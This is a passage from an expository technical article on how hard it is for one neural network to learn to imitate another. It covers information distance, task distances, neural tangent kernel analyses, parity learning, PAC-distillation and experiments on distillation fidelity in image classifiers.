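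Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this thought experiment. They measured how much information an image classifier gained from several datasets, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on MNIST. The network pretrained on MNIST gained only a little from MNIST with its labels shuffled. It gained much more from Japanese characters or the English alphabet, though less than a network starting from random weights. Pretraining on digits helped least with pictures of clothes. The researchers suggest that digits and characters share stroke patterns, which would also explain why the pretraining helped less with clothes.

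A trained start can also be a handicap, so the training effort from a trained start doesn't only measure missing knowledge. Bornschein and colleagues cite evidence that a network trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it often generalises worse than one trained on all of it from the beginning, even when both parts come from the same source. In such a case $L(f \to g)$ may exceed $L(R \to g)$, making the number of bits saved by starting from $f$ negative even though $f$ contains useful knowledge about $g$.

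### The shortest program

Code lengths depend on the student and the training method, but Kolmogorov complexity, a quantity from algorithmic information theory, depends on neither. The complexity $K(y)$ of a string $y$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $y$, and the conditional complexity $K(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. Using a different programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant.

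A prequential code is one such program. It consists of a routine that trains the student and decodes the message, followed by the message itself. If $y$ is the list of $g$'s answers, then

$$K(y \mid f, \text{inputs}) \le L(f \to g) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the routine. As *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out, the code length is only an upper bound, since learning by prediction is one way to compress the data and a model together, but not necessarily the best.

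The bound can be arbitrarily loose. Training effort can exceed Kolmogorov complexity by any amount, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include the time it would take to find the program. Given $f$, the shortest program that outputs the answers of the last section's classifier with a secret rule needs little more than the 128-bit key and a few lines of code, however long the list of inputs. Suppose a student starts as $f$ and gives each answer a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exception, but can't predict which ones are. Each exception adds about 10 bits to its training effort, and every other answer adds a tiny amount. The total is about 11,400 bits over a million inputs and 11.4 million over a billion.

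Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, turned conditional complexity into a distance. They defined the distance between two strings as the length of the shortest program that can compute either one from the other. Up to a logarithmic term, this equals

$$E(x, y) = \max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}$$

The larger of the two is enough for a program that works in both directions, because the instructions for the two directions can overlap. For two unrelated random strings of $n$ bits, turning the first into the second takes $n$ bits of instructions, and so does the reverse. A single $n$-bit list of the positions where they differ does both jobs, so the total is $n$ rather than $2n$. Bennett and colleagues proved that this overlap is always possible, apart from the logarithmic term.

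A distance must be zero when two things are identical and only then, be the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from $x$ to $z$ is never longer than going through $y$. *The similarity metric* reports that information distance satisfies these conditions up to an additive constant, and that it is the smallest, again up to a constant, in a broad class of distances that a computer can approximate from above. The triangle inequality holds because a program that turns $x$ into $y$ can be followed by one that turns $y$ into $z$, and together they turn $x$ into $z$.

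Applying this distance to neural networks requires choosing a string to represent each network. The files that contain their weights are a poor choice because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two files can describe the same function and still be far apart. If the files differ only by a random shuffle of a layer of 1,000 neurons, describing the new order takes about 8,500 bits. A list of each network's answers to a fixed set of inputs avoids this problem but ignores every input outside the set.

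### A distance between tasks

In *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) apply conditional complexity to learning. They wanted to predict how hard it would be to fine-tune a network for one task after training it on another. They define a task as a finite dataset of inputs and labels, so a set of inputs paired with a teacher's answers counts as one.

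They start with the best models for a single dataset $D$. Let $p$ be a model, $L_D(p)$ its total log loss on the dataset and $K(p)$ its Kolmogorov complexity. The best models minimise

$$L_D(p) + \beta K(p)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of complexity. If several models tie, only the simplest of them count. This requirement rules out memorisation. When the labels are random, a model that memorises them all is no better on this measure (at $\beta = 1$) than one that gives every class the same probability, and the second is much simpler. Random labels are therefore very hard to memorise but trivial to learn, because there is nothing in them to learn.

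The distance from task $D_1$ to task $D_2$ is then

$$d_\beta(D_1 \to D_2) = \max_{p_1} \min_{p_2} K(p_2 \mid p_1)$$

where $p_1$ ranges over the best models for the first task and $p_2$ over those for the second. In words, start from the least convenient of the best models for the first task, and find the shortest program that turns it into one of the best models for the second. Achille and colleagues prove that this distance is never negative, that a task's distance from itself is at most a constant and that the triangle inequality holds up to a constant. They left out symmetry on purpose, because a network that has learned a complex task should find it easy to learn a simple one, but not the other way round.

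No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the experiments instead use a measure of the information in a network's weights. Roughly, a weight contains a lot of information if a small change to it would greatly increase the loss, and none if it could take any value without affecting the loss. The computable distance from one task to another is the information needed to solve both together minus the information needed to solve the first. On the paper's scale, the distance from MNIST to CIFAR-100 is 0.64, and −0.01 in the opposite direction. Inverting the colours in a set of clothing pictures produces a task very close to the original, with distances of 0.12 in one direction and 0.07 in the other.

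The authors acknowledge that this version is not a true distance. Some of the published estimates are clearly negative, such as −0.18 from the natural objects in CIFAR-100 to the artificial ones. The estimates also violate the triangle inequality. The direct estimate from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is 0.52, but the route through the artificial objects totals only 0.32, with 0.25 from CIFAR-10 to the artificial objects and 0.07 from there to all of CIFAR-100.

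Even the ideal version gives only a lower bound on the difficulty of fine-tuning, because two tasks may be close without gradient descent being able to get from one to the other. Achille and colleagues give the example of a set of images and slightly blurred copies of them. These seem to be almost the same task, yet earlier experiments found that a network trained on one could not be fine-tuned to solve the other. Their explanation is that early training on blurred images leads the network towards a solution far from any of the best solutions for the sharp ones. Gradient descent takes small steps, each of which improves on the last, and there may be no such path between the two.

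### Which conditions imitation cost satisfies

The table shows which of the three conditions each measurable form of training effort satisfies, and includes information distance for comparison. The entries apply when all the networks have the same architecture and the experimenter uses the same inputs and training method throughout.

| Measure | Zero for identical networks | Same in both directions | Triangle inequality |
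|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from a random start | No | No | Yes, but trivially |
| Cost from a trained start | Yes | No | No |
| Larger of the two costs from a trained start | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information distance | Up to a constant | Yes | Up to a constant |

A distance should be zero between identical networks. A student that starts as an exact copy of the teacher needs no training, so the training effort to reach any threshold is zero. Its code length isn't zero unless the teacher is certain of every answer. If the teacher gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 every time, a perfect copy still needs 0.15 bits for each of those answers, or 152 bits for 1,000. The experimenter has to subtract this amount. A student that starts from random weights has everything to learn, even if it has the teacher's architecture, so imitating an identical network takes as much effort as imitating any equally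 complex one.

The condition also requires that the training effort be zero only when the two networks are identical. No tolerance above zero can guarantee this. For example, at a tolerance of 0.1%, the student with the secret rule as its teacher needed no training, even though the two were not identical. At best, zero effort shows that two networks match to within the tolerance on the inputs tested.

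Training effort can depend on direction, which violates the symmetry required of a distance. Suppose $f$ is a good digit classifier and $g$ outputs "7" for every input. A student that starts as $f$ can learn $g$ from a handful of examples, because it only needs to raise a single bias. A student that starts as $g$, with nothing useful in its earlier layers, has to learn to classify digits from scratch. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) rejects $K(y \mid x)$ as a distance for the same reason. The empty string is easy to compute from any string, but a long random string isn't close to it.

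If the student starts from random weights, the training effort depends only on the teacher, so the triangle inequality requires only that imitating $h$ take no more effort than imitating $g$ and then $h$. If the student starts from trained weights, the inequality can fail badly. For example, adding a huge number to the digit classifier $f$'s bias for 7 produces a network $m$ (for "masked") that answers "7" to everything. Adding the same number to the same bias in a network with random weights produces a network $b$ (for "blank"). If the number is large enough, the outputs of $m$ and $b$ agree to within any chosen tolerance.

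Suppose the training method adjusts the biases first and the other weights afterwards. Training $b$ to imitate $m$ takes no effort, since their outputs already match. Training $m$ to imitate $f$ takes very little, since only one bias is wrong. But training $b$ to imitate $f$ directly means learning to read digits. The route through $m$ seems to take so little effort only because the student from the first stage matches $m$'s outputs but has none of its useful layers. Imitation runs can't be chained the way programs can, with the output of one as the input of the next, because the first run only reproduces $m$'s outputs and the second has to start from $m$'s weights.

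The example also shows that the training effort from a trained start is not a distance between functions, because $m$ and $b$ compute the same function but one is an excellent starting point for $f$ and the other is useless.

### Two repairs

An experimenter can make the measure symmetric by taking the larger of $L(f \to g)$ and $L(g \to f)$, as in information distance, or by adding them. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* notes that for conditional complexities the sum always lies between the larger value and twice that value. The same holds for any two nonnegative numbers, so the two symmetric measures differ by at most a factor of two. Neither restores the triangle inequality, because in the example above $m$ is still at zero distance from $b$ and close to $f$, while $b$ and $f$ are still far apart.

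Combining the two directions into a single number also discards information. If $g$ is easy to learn from $f$ but $f$ is hard to learn from $g$, then $f$ may already contain most of what $g$ does, or $g$ may be a much simpler network. A single number would not distinguish this pair from two networks that are equally hard to learn from each other, so reporting the effort in each direction is more informative.

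The second repair corrects for the teacher's complexity with the self-imitation baseline, which is the cost of imitating $g$ for a student with $g$'s own architecture and fresh random weights. Write $R_g$ for this student. The excess cost of any other student $S$ is

$$C_\varepsilon(S \to g) - C_\varepsilon(R_g \to g)$$

The usefulness of this excess depends on the weights $S$ starts with. If they are also random, the excess compares only architectures. It is zero on average for any two networks with the same architecture, even if one recognises digits and the other clothes. It can be negative if $S$'s architecture is better suited to learning from the distillation data than the teacher's. With a random start, the excess can therefore show whether a difference in architecture makes a teacher harder to copy, but not whether two trained networks are alike.

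When a student starts from a trained network, comparing it with the baseline shows how much the earlier training helps. Suppose the two students in the earlier table imitate the same teacher, whose entropy averages 0.5 bits per answer. The fast one started as $f$, and the slow one started with the teacher's architecture and random weights. Subtracting 500 bits of entropy from each total leaves 282 bits for the trained start and 1,661 for the baseline. Learning the teacher from $f$ therefore takes 83% fewer bits than learning it from random weights. If the baseline had also been 282 bits, the result from $f$ would show only that the teacher was simple.

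Dividing by the baseline solves the problem of the network that always answers "7". A student needs little training to imitate it whether it starts from $f$ or from random weights, so the ratio is nowhere near zero and $f$ is not counted as similar to it. The ratio is zero for a student that starts as an exact copy, 1 when the starting point doesn't help and more than 1 when it makes learning harder. The ratio becomes unreliable when both training efforts are tiny, and it still doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

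The correction also requires self-imitation to succeed. If $R_g$ never comes within $\varepsilon$ of its teacher, as often happens with image classifiers at strict tolerances, the baseline is undefined, and the experimenter has to compare the errors that remain after a fixed amount of training instead.

Without the triangle inequality, low training effort from $f$ to $g$ and from $g$ to $h$ does not guarantee low effort from $f$ to $h$. An experimenter who wants to compare 100 networks therefore has to train a student for every ordered pair. That takes 9,900 runs, plus 100 for the baselines, and more if any are repeated to average out the randomness of training.

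## What makes one network hard for another to learn

Predicting how many training steps a student needs to imitate a teacher, without running the training, would save a lot of work. If the student is linear, a little calculus gives the exact number. Even then, two teachers' outputs can be equally far from the student's while one teacher takes a hundred times as many steps to imitate as the other.

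### A student simple enough to solve by hand

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary independently around zero. The variance of $x_1$ is 1 and that of $x_2$ is only 0.01, so $x_2$ is typically a tenth as large. The teacher outputs $v_1x_1 + v_2x_2$ and the student outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $x_i$ and $\delta_i = v_i - w_i$ the gap between the two weights on it. The mean squared difference between the outputs is then

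$$\lambda_1\delta_1^2 + \lambda_2\delta_2^2$$

The student minimises half of this quantity by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each gap shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dt} = -\eta\lambda_i\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i(t) = \delta_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, and $t$ is roughly the number of ordinary steps. The table compares two teachers at $\eta = 0.1$. Each differs from the student in only one weight.

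| | First teacher | Second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the input concerned | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gap in the weight | 1 | 10 |
| Mean squared output difference | 1 | 1 |
| Steps to cut the output error tenfold | 23 | 2,303 |

For the second teacher, the slope of the loss is ten times smaller at the start, and the weight has to move ten times as far. A higher learning rate helps only up to a point. In ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies gap $i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. At $\eta = 1$, the student matches the first teacher in one step but needs 230 steps for the second. If $\eta$ is above 2, any error in the first weight grows with each step.

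The hundredfold difference comes from using gradient descent on inputs of such unequal size, not from the second teacher being more complicated than the first. If the experimenter divides each input by its standard deviation before training, both variances become 1, both gaps become 1 and both teachers take 23 steps. Somebody who knows that the teacher is linear doesn't need gradient descent, because two examples give two equations in two unknowns.

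### Noise in the teacher's answers

The example assumed that the student could use the teacher's exact output and average over all possible inputs. In practice it trains on one batch of examples at a time, and the answers may be noisy. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) analysed the effect of this noise in generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. Their teacher uses all the inputs, while the student gets only some of them. They proved that the student converges to the same weights whether it trains on the true labels or on the teacher's predictions, but converges faster on the predictions.

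Suppose the true label is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 3, and this time both inputs have a variance of 1. The teacher outputs $x_1 + x_2$, and the student sees only $x_1$. When trained on the labels, the best possible student has an error variance of 4, of which 3 comes from the noise and 1 from the input it can't see. When it is trained on the teacher's predictions, only the unseen input contributes, so the variance is 1. For large training sets, the student therefore needs four times as many labels as predictions to estimate its weight equally well. If the labels had no noise, the teacher's predictions would offer no advantage.

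In these models, a true label is a random draw from the distribution that the ideal teacher predicts. The theorem therefore also compares training on a teacher's probabilities with training on answers sampled from them. For a yes-or-no question, a sampled answer has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability of a yes. The variance is 0.25 when the teacher is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Imitating an undecided teacher from its sampled answers can therefore take much more data than imitating a confident one, even if the two teachers' probabilities are equally easy to learn.

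Xie and colleagues report that experiments with images and GPT-2, an early language model, matched their predictions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression with many inputs. When the student can represent only part of what the teacher can, it converges faster when trained on the teacher's outputs than on the original labels.

### From linear students to wide networks

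A neural network's output isn't a linear function of its inputs. But if the weights change only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is almost linear in the weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$ is a list with one number per weight, which records how much the output for $x$ would change if that weight increased slightly. For a network with a single output, the neural tangent kernel multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

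$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x')$$

The kernel measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the student's output for $x$. If it is zero, correcting the student on one input doesn't change its answer on the other.

Let $K$ be the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and let $r$ be the list of differences between the student's and the teacher's outputs on those inputs. With a squared loss, gradient flow gives

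$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta K r$$

The linear student followed the same equation, with variances in place of $K$. With $K$, the separate directions are its eigenvectors, which are patterns of error across the inputs that shrink without changing shape. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$.

Suppose two similar photographs have a kernel value of 0.98 between them and 1 between each photograph and itself. The eigenvectors of the table $K$ are then an equal error on both photographs, with an eigenvalue of 1.98, and opposite errors on the two, with an eigenvalue of 0.02. The student therefore learns 99 times as fast from a teacher that answers $+1$ to both photographs as from one that answers $+1$ to the first and $-1$ to the second. In general, a teacher is hard to learn when it gives different answers to inputs for which the student's gradients are nearly the same.

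Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, condense this into one number. If $Y$ is the list of the teacher's answers, its supervision complexity is

$$Y^\top K^{-1} Y$$

In the linearised student, this is the squared length of the smallest weight change that fits all the answers exactly. It is about 1 for the teacher that treats the two photographs alike and 100 for the one that separates them. If the student's initial outputs aren't zero, they must be subtracted from $Y$ first. Starting the student from trained weights can therefore help by leaving smaller differences to learn or by providing a kernel that suits them better.

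A student may also need more data to learn from a teacher with higher supervision complexity. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the student's error on new inputs that rises with the complexity of the teacher's answers. If the complexity stays constant as the training set grows, the main term of the limit falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so a teacher with a hundred times the complexity needs a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. Because this is only an upper limit, the student may actually need much less data. For purely random labels, the complexity grows with the data, so the guarantee never becomes useful.

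They then measured the complexity of a real teacher's answers. The student was a widened LeNet, an old, simple image classifier, which had to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into two groups. At the start of the student's training, a fully trained teacher's answers were as complex for it as random labels. Checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its own training, gave much less complex answers, and the complexity rose smoothly with each checkpoint. On the full 100-class task, students that imitated the checkpoints in order reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for students that imitated the finished teacher throughout and 72.0% for the teacher itself. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but they fit the prediction that a finished teacher is hard for an untrained student to imitate.

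The kernel equation is exact only if the kernel stays fixed, which is nearly true of very wide networks and of networks whose weights hardly move. An ordinary network's kernel changes as the network learns. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) notes that trained networks do better than their fixed-kernel versions on tasks built up from simpler functions, and gives a mathematical example, with inputs on a circle, in which the fixed kernel does exponentially worse than it needs to. For teachers of this kind, a prediction based on the student's initial kernel could greatly exaggerate how hard they are to imitate.

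### Can the distance between kernels predict the cost?

Supervision complexity depends on the student's kernel and the teacher's answers. *On the Relationship Between Neural Tangent Kernel Frobenius Distance and Distillation Sample Complexity* (2025), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes also using the teacher's kernel to estimate how hard a distillation will be before anyone runs it. Such estimates could also help developers who want their models to resist copying.

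The proposal has two unproven steps. The first is a conjecture that, under the assumptions of the kernel account, the difficulty of distillation has a lower bound set by the distance between the teacher's and the student's kernel tables. This is the Frobenius distance in the title, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries. The second step is a heuristic that replaces this distance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of representational similarity that compares how two networks' activations group the same inputs. CKA is much easier to compute, but the substitution assumes that networks with similar activations also learn in similar ways.

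As a network trains, its kernel tends to align with the answers it is learning, so a trained teacher's outputs should be easy to learn for a student with a similar kernel. If the student's kernel is very different, the same outputs may be spread over directions the student learns slowly.

But the teacher's kernel has no direct role in the kernel account, because the teacher appears in the equation for $r$ only through its outputs. Two teachers with the same outputs but different kernels would take a student the same effort to imitate. The classifier $m$ from the last section, which always answers "7", is an extreme case. The untrained network $b$ already matches its outputs, although the two have very different earlier layers and so very different kernels. A lower bound based on kernel distance would have to exclude such pairs.

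The kernel account is exact for infinitely wide networks, but their kernel depends only on the architecture and the scale of the random initial weights, and training doesn't change it. A digit classifier and a clothing classifier of the same design would therefore have the same kernel and a distance of zero. The bound would still be true, but it couldn't be used to compare what the two networks had learned.

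Experiments so far leave the conjecture open. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the more a student's final kernel resembled its teacher's, the more accurate the student was on new images. The student's agreement with the teacher on the training images had no clear relationship with its accuracy. However, they compared the kernels after distillation, so the result can't show that a comparison beforehand would have predicted the difficulty of learning. *Feature Kernel Distillation* (He and Ozay, 2022) studies a simpler kernel, computed from the last layer's activations, and shows in a theoretical model that it depends heavily on the initial weights. If a trained network's tangent kernel does too, two training runs of the same network from different initial weights could give different predictions of how hard it is to imitate.

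### Teachers that examples can hardly reveal

In the kernel account, a network learns even the slow directions with enough training. Some functions that a very small network can compute are far harder to learn from examples.

Suppose a teacher network reads 100 switches, each on or off, and outputs 1 if an odd number of ten particular switches are on, a function called a parity. If the switches are set at random, a student that knows only nine of the ten can't predict the output better than chance, because the tenth is as likely to be on as off. The parity of any other set of switches, including any single switch, is also uncorrelated with the output. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten switches out of 100, and the student gets no sign that a guess is partly right.

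A parity is a special case of a junta, a function that depends on only $k$ of its $d$ inputs. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, reports the standard conjecture that learning juntas from noisy data takes at least on the order of $d^k$ operations. With $k = 10$, doubling the number of inputs would multiply the work by about a thousand. Theorists have proved this bound for statistical-query methods, which can use averages over the data but not individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description because a gradient is an average over a batch, provided the calculation isn't precise enough to recover single examples.

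Shallow networks can also be this hard to learn. A network with one hidden layer of ten units can compute parity exactly by adding up the ten relevant switches and applying a zigzag function that is 0 for even totals and 1 for odd ones. If this network is the teacher, a student with the same architecture but random initial weights still faces the whole search. This worst case is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, because a network that learned such a parity from examples would have had to complete the same search, though somebody could write one into a network's weights.

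The difficulty also depends on the learning method. If the teacher never makes an error, each answer gives an equation in 100 unknowns, where all that matters is whether the total is odd or even. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve these equations by elimination, as taught in school for simultaneous equations. A statistical-query method can't do this because it never uses individual examples. If some of the answers are wrong at random, the equations contradict each other, and nobody knows a fast method for large cases, a difficulty that some encryption schemes rely on.

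The problem becomes easy again if the experimenter can choose the inputs. Turning on one switch at a time takes only 100 queries, because the teacher outputs 1 for exactly the ten switches that matter. For juntas in general, Boix-Adserà cites a method that recovers the function exactly from chosen queries. The number of queries grows roughly as $k\log d + 2^k$, so having more irrelevant inputs adds few queries.

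Language models can also be harder to learn from samples than from queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies models whose logits, arranged in a table of prompts against continuations, are combinations of a few underlying patterns. Even with two patterns, such a model's text can contain a hidden noisy parity, so no known algorithm can feasibly learn the model from samples. An algorithm that can choose prompts and read the logits, however, can learn a close copy in polynomial time. But if secure pseudorandom functions exist, the secret rule in the earlier thought experiment is infeasible to learn even with queries.

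Checkpoints from a teacher's training can supply some of the missing information. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) trained students on parities of a few switches among many. Students that imitated a series of the teacher's checkpoints needed provably fewer examples, a benefit that the finished teacher's outputs alone didn't provide. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) gets a similar reduction from the finished teacher by also using its internal activations. The student first trains to match the teacher's first layer, which reveals the relevant switches because their weights differ noticeably from the others, and then learns the parity. The number of examples a student needs to imitate a given function can therefore depend on what it can observe of the teacher.

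### Distillation with the teacher's weights in hand

Boix-Adserà's theory assumes that the learning algorithm may inspect the whole teacher. It adapts PAC-learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. In PAC-learning, an algorithm receives random inputs with the correct labels and must find a good approximation to the unknown function. In PAC-distillation, it receives random inputs $S$ and the complete teacher $f$, including its weights.

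Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of possible teachers and $\mathcal{G}$ the class of allowed students. An algorithm $A$ distils $\mathcal{F}$ into $\mathcal{G}$ with $n$ examples if, for every teacher $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ and every distribution $D$ of inputs,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{error}_{f,D}(A(S, f)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where the error is the disagreement between student and teacher, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

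PAC-distillation is trivial when teachers and students belong to the same class, because the algorithm can return the teacher itself. A student trained from random weights would still need as much training as the self-imitation baseline. PAC-distillation therefore measures how hard it is to translate a known function into another form, such as a decision tree, and leaves out most of the work of discovering the function through gradient training.

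Distilling can need much less data than learning because the algorithm can work out the teacher's answer to any input and needs examples only to find out which inputs are common. Boix-Adserà proved that if distillation to any desired accuracy is possible, about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed rate of disagreement and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. This holds however complicated the classes of teacher and student are. For 99% agreement with a 5% chance of failure, that is about 300 examples.

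The proof applies when the possible inputs can be listed one after another. The algorithm arranges them in ever larger finite sets and picks the smallest one that contains all 300 examples. It then returns a student that matches the teacher on every input in that set. The student can disagree with the teacher on more than 1% of inputs only if all 300 examples miss a region that contains more than 1% of the probability. The chance of that is below $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. But the theorem doesn't limit the amount of computation, so finding the matching student might take far too long.

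The saving in examples can disappear when no allowed student matches the teacher. The goal is then to find a student whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best allowed student's. Boix-Adserà shows the problem with a teacher that always outputs 0. The inputs come in $m$ pairs. Every allowed student outputs 1 on exactly one input in each pair, and so gets that input wrong. The best student makes its mistakes on the rarer input of each pair. If one input is only slightly rarer than the other, the algorithm has to see many examples of every pair to tell which is rarer, and the total number it needs grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. The difficulty comes entirely from the limits on the students, since no teacher could be simpler.

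Imitating a teacher takes fewer examples if some model in the student's class closely matches it. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) distils an ensemble into a single model from a class in which one member differs from the ensemble only on the rare inputs where the ensemble is wrong. The error then falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many examples. In the worst case, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the same improvement takes a hundred times as many.

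### Reading a decision tree out of a network

An algorithm needs to exploit some structure in the teacher to distil it with less computation as well as less data. Boix-Adserà's main example is a network that has learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input in which each answer determines the next question. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. The problem remains NP-hard even if the algorithm can query the network on any input.

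Assuming that the teacher satisfies the linear representation hypothesis avoids this problem. For a decision tree, this means that for each partial path through the tree, some weighted sum of the teacher's activations computes that path. For example, one such sum might equal 1 whenever the third input is on and the seventh is off, and 0 otherwise. The weights in each sum must also stay below a fixed size.

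The algorithm first tests all paths with one question and keeps those that the activations represent. It extends each of these by one question and tests again, repeating this until it reaches the depth of the tree. It then assembles the best tree from the paths it has kept. The algorithm needs the limit on the size of the weights, because that limit bounds how many different paths the network can represent and so keeps the list of paths from growing too long.

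Boix-Adserà tried this on networks that had learned random trees over 100 inputs. For trees with three levels of questions, the algorithm tested about 18,000 paths, or 1.4% of those possible, and the extracted trees were right on 100% of inputs, to the nearest percent, for all five networks. With five levels, it tested about 540,000 paths, less than 0.04% of the total, and did equally well on four of the five networks. The tree extracted from the fifth was right on 97% of inputs. These networks had learned functions that were small trees, but Boix-Adserà thinks small trees almost certainly can't replace a large language model, partly because such models memorise so much information.

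The student's structure also has to suit the function the teacher computes. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, consider networks that answer questions about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. One question is whether two given points are joined by a path of at most two lines. A graph neural network can answer it by applying the same small rule at every point a few times. An ordinary decision tree can't reuse a rule this way, and the size it needs grows faster than any power of the number of points.

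Le and Weber extend the method for trees to students that are graph networks, and prove that it works if the teacher's activations represent the simple steps of the computation. The running time is reasonable only for a fixed number of points, a constant number of repetitions and a shallow rule. They present the work as a theoretical result rather than a practical method for large graphs.

### Recovering a function without training

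Extracting a tree or a junta copies the teacher's function without training a student by gradient descent. Research on model extraction, which studies how much of a private model outsiders can reconstruct from its outputs, has developed similar methods for copying neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues (2020), and Carlini and colleagues in related work, showed that direct methods can recover the function of some small networks almost exactly, while students trained with the same kind of access remain only approximate copies. A large error after training therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's outputs lack the information needed to copy it, since gradient descent may have failed to use that information.

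## Image classifiers: why identical networks fail to copy each other

A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle become an exact copy, because the teacher's own weights would fit it. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues found that gradient descent often fails to find those weights, or any others that compute the same function. If it found them reliably, any error left after training would point to a real difference between student and teacher.

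The first experiment produced a close copy. The teacher was a LeNet-5, a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits, trained on only 200 MNIST images. This kept its accuracy between 84% and 86%, so a student could not closely match it just by classifying digits correctly. The student had the same architecture and trained on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST images and up to 698,000 more from EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters. With enough images, it agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test set.

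The same experiment failed on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier with shortcuts that carry activations past some of its layers. To get more images for distillation, the researchers used a generator, a network trained to produce pictures like those in CIFAR-100. Adding these images made the student match its teacher more closely, but the two still agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as the two became more alike.

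### Ruling out causes

A student with the same architecture as its teacher has enough capacity to match it, so limited capacity can't explain the failure. Capacity might matter when the teacher is an ensemble, but doubling the student's depth in that case raised test agreement by only two or three percentage points.

Capacity had been a popular explanation for students' disappointing results. Cho and Hariharan's *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* found that a smaller, less accurate teacher often produced a more accurate student than a larger one did, a surprising result that Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) recount in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* Researchers came to call this the capacity gap. It concerns accuracy, but fidelity can behave differently, and Stanton and colleagues found that a single student matched large ensembles more closely than small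 ones.

The failure also occurred beyond ResNets and CIFAR-100. With VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts, test agreement never exceeded 85%, even when the teacher was an ensemble. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 student agreed with a ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5% of test images. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative agreed with a teacher of the same design on 86.5% of test reviews.

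Stanton and colleagues tested whether the students had seen too few images, or the wrong ones, by training them to imitate an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks on altered copies of the CIFAR-100 photographs. The best alteration was mixup, which blends two pictures into one. At a temperature of 4, students trained with mixup agreed with the ensemble on 86% of test images, compared with 84.5% for students trained with ordinary flips and crops. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made the students worse at imitating the ensemble.

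They also tested whether it was a mistake to reuse the teacher's training images, on which a teacher is unusually confident. They split the training set in half, trained the teachers on one half, and distilled students on one half, the other or both. Students distilled on the half the teacher had never seen matched it better, although they were less accurate. The best agreement was still only about 85%.

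The remaining possible explanation was the training itself. Students often failed to match the teacher even on the distillation data. With 50,000 generated images in that data, a ResNet-56 matched a teacher with the same architecture on 95% of them. With rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, agreement was between 80% and 90%, and with all three combined it fell to 60%.

Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is a root cause of low fidelity, but their results suggest that it isn't the only one. With just flips and crops, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the distillation data and still differed from them on new images. Gradient descent had worked in that case, but the distillation images didn't determine the teacher's outputs on other images. More varied images would determine more of the teacher's function, but they also make the teacher harder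 to match. Combining the alterations gave the worst agreement in training, yet better test agreement than some of the milder ones.

### Starting part of the way to the teacher

To study optimisation more closely, the researchers used a ResNet-20, a smaller network that fails to match a teacher with the same architecture in training, even with flips and crops. They replaced its batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics collected during training, because two networks with identical weights can have different statistics and so give different answers. That would have made it harder to test whether the student could reach the teacher's weights.

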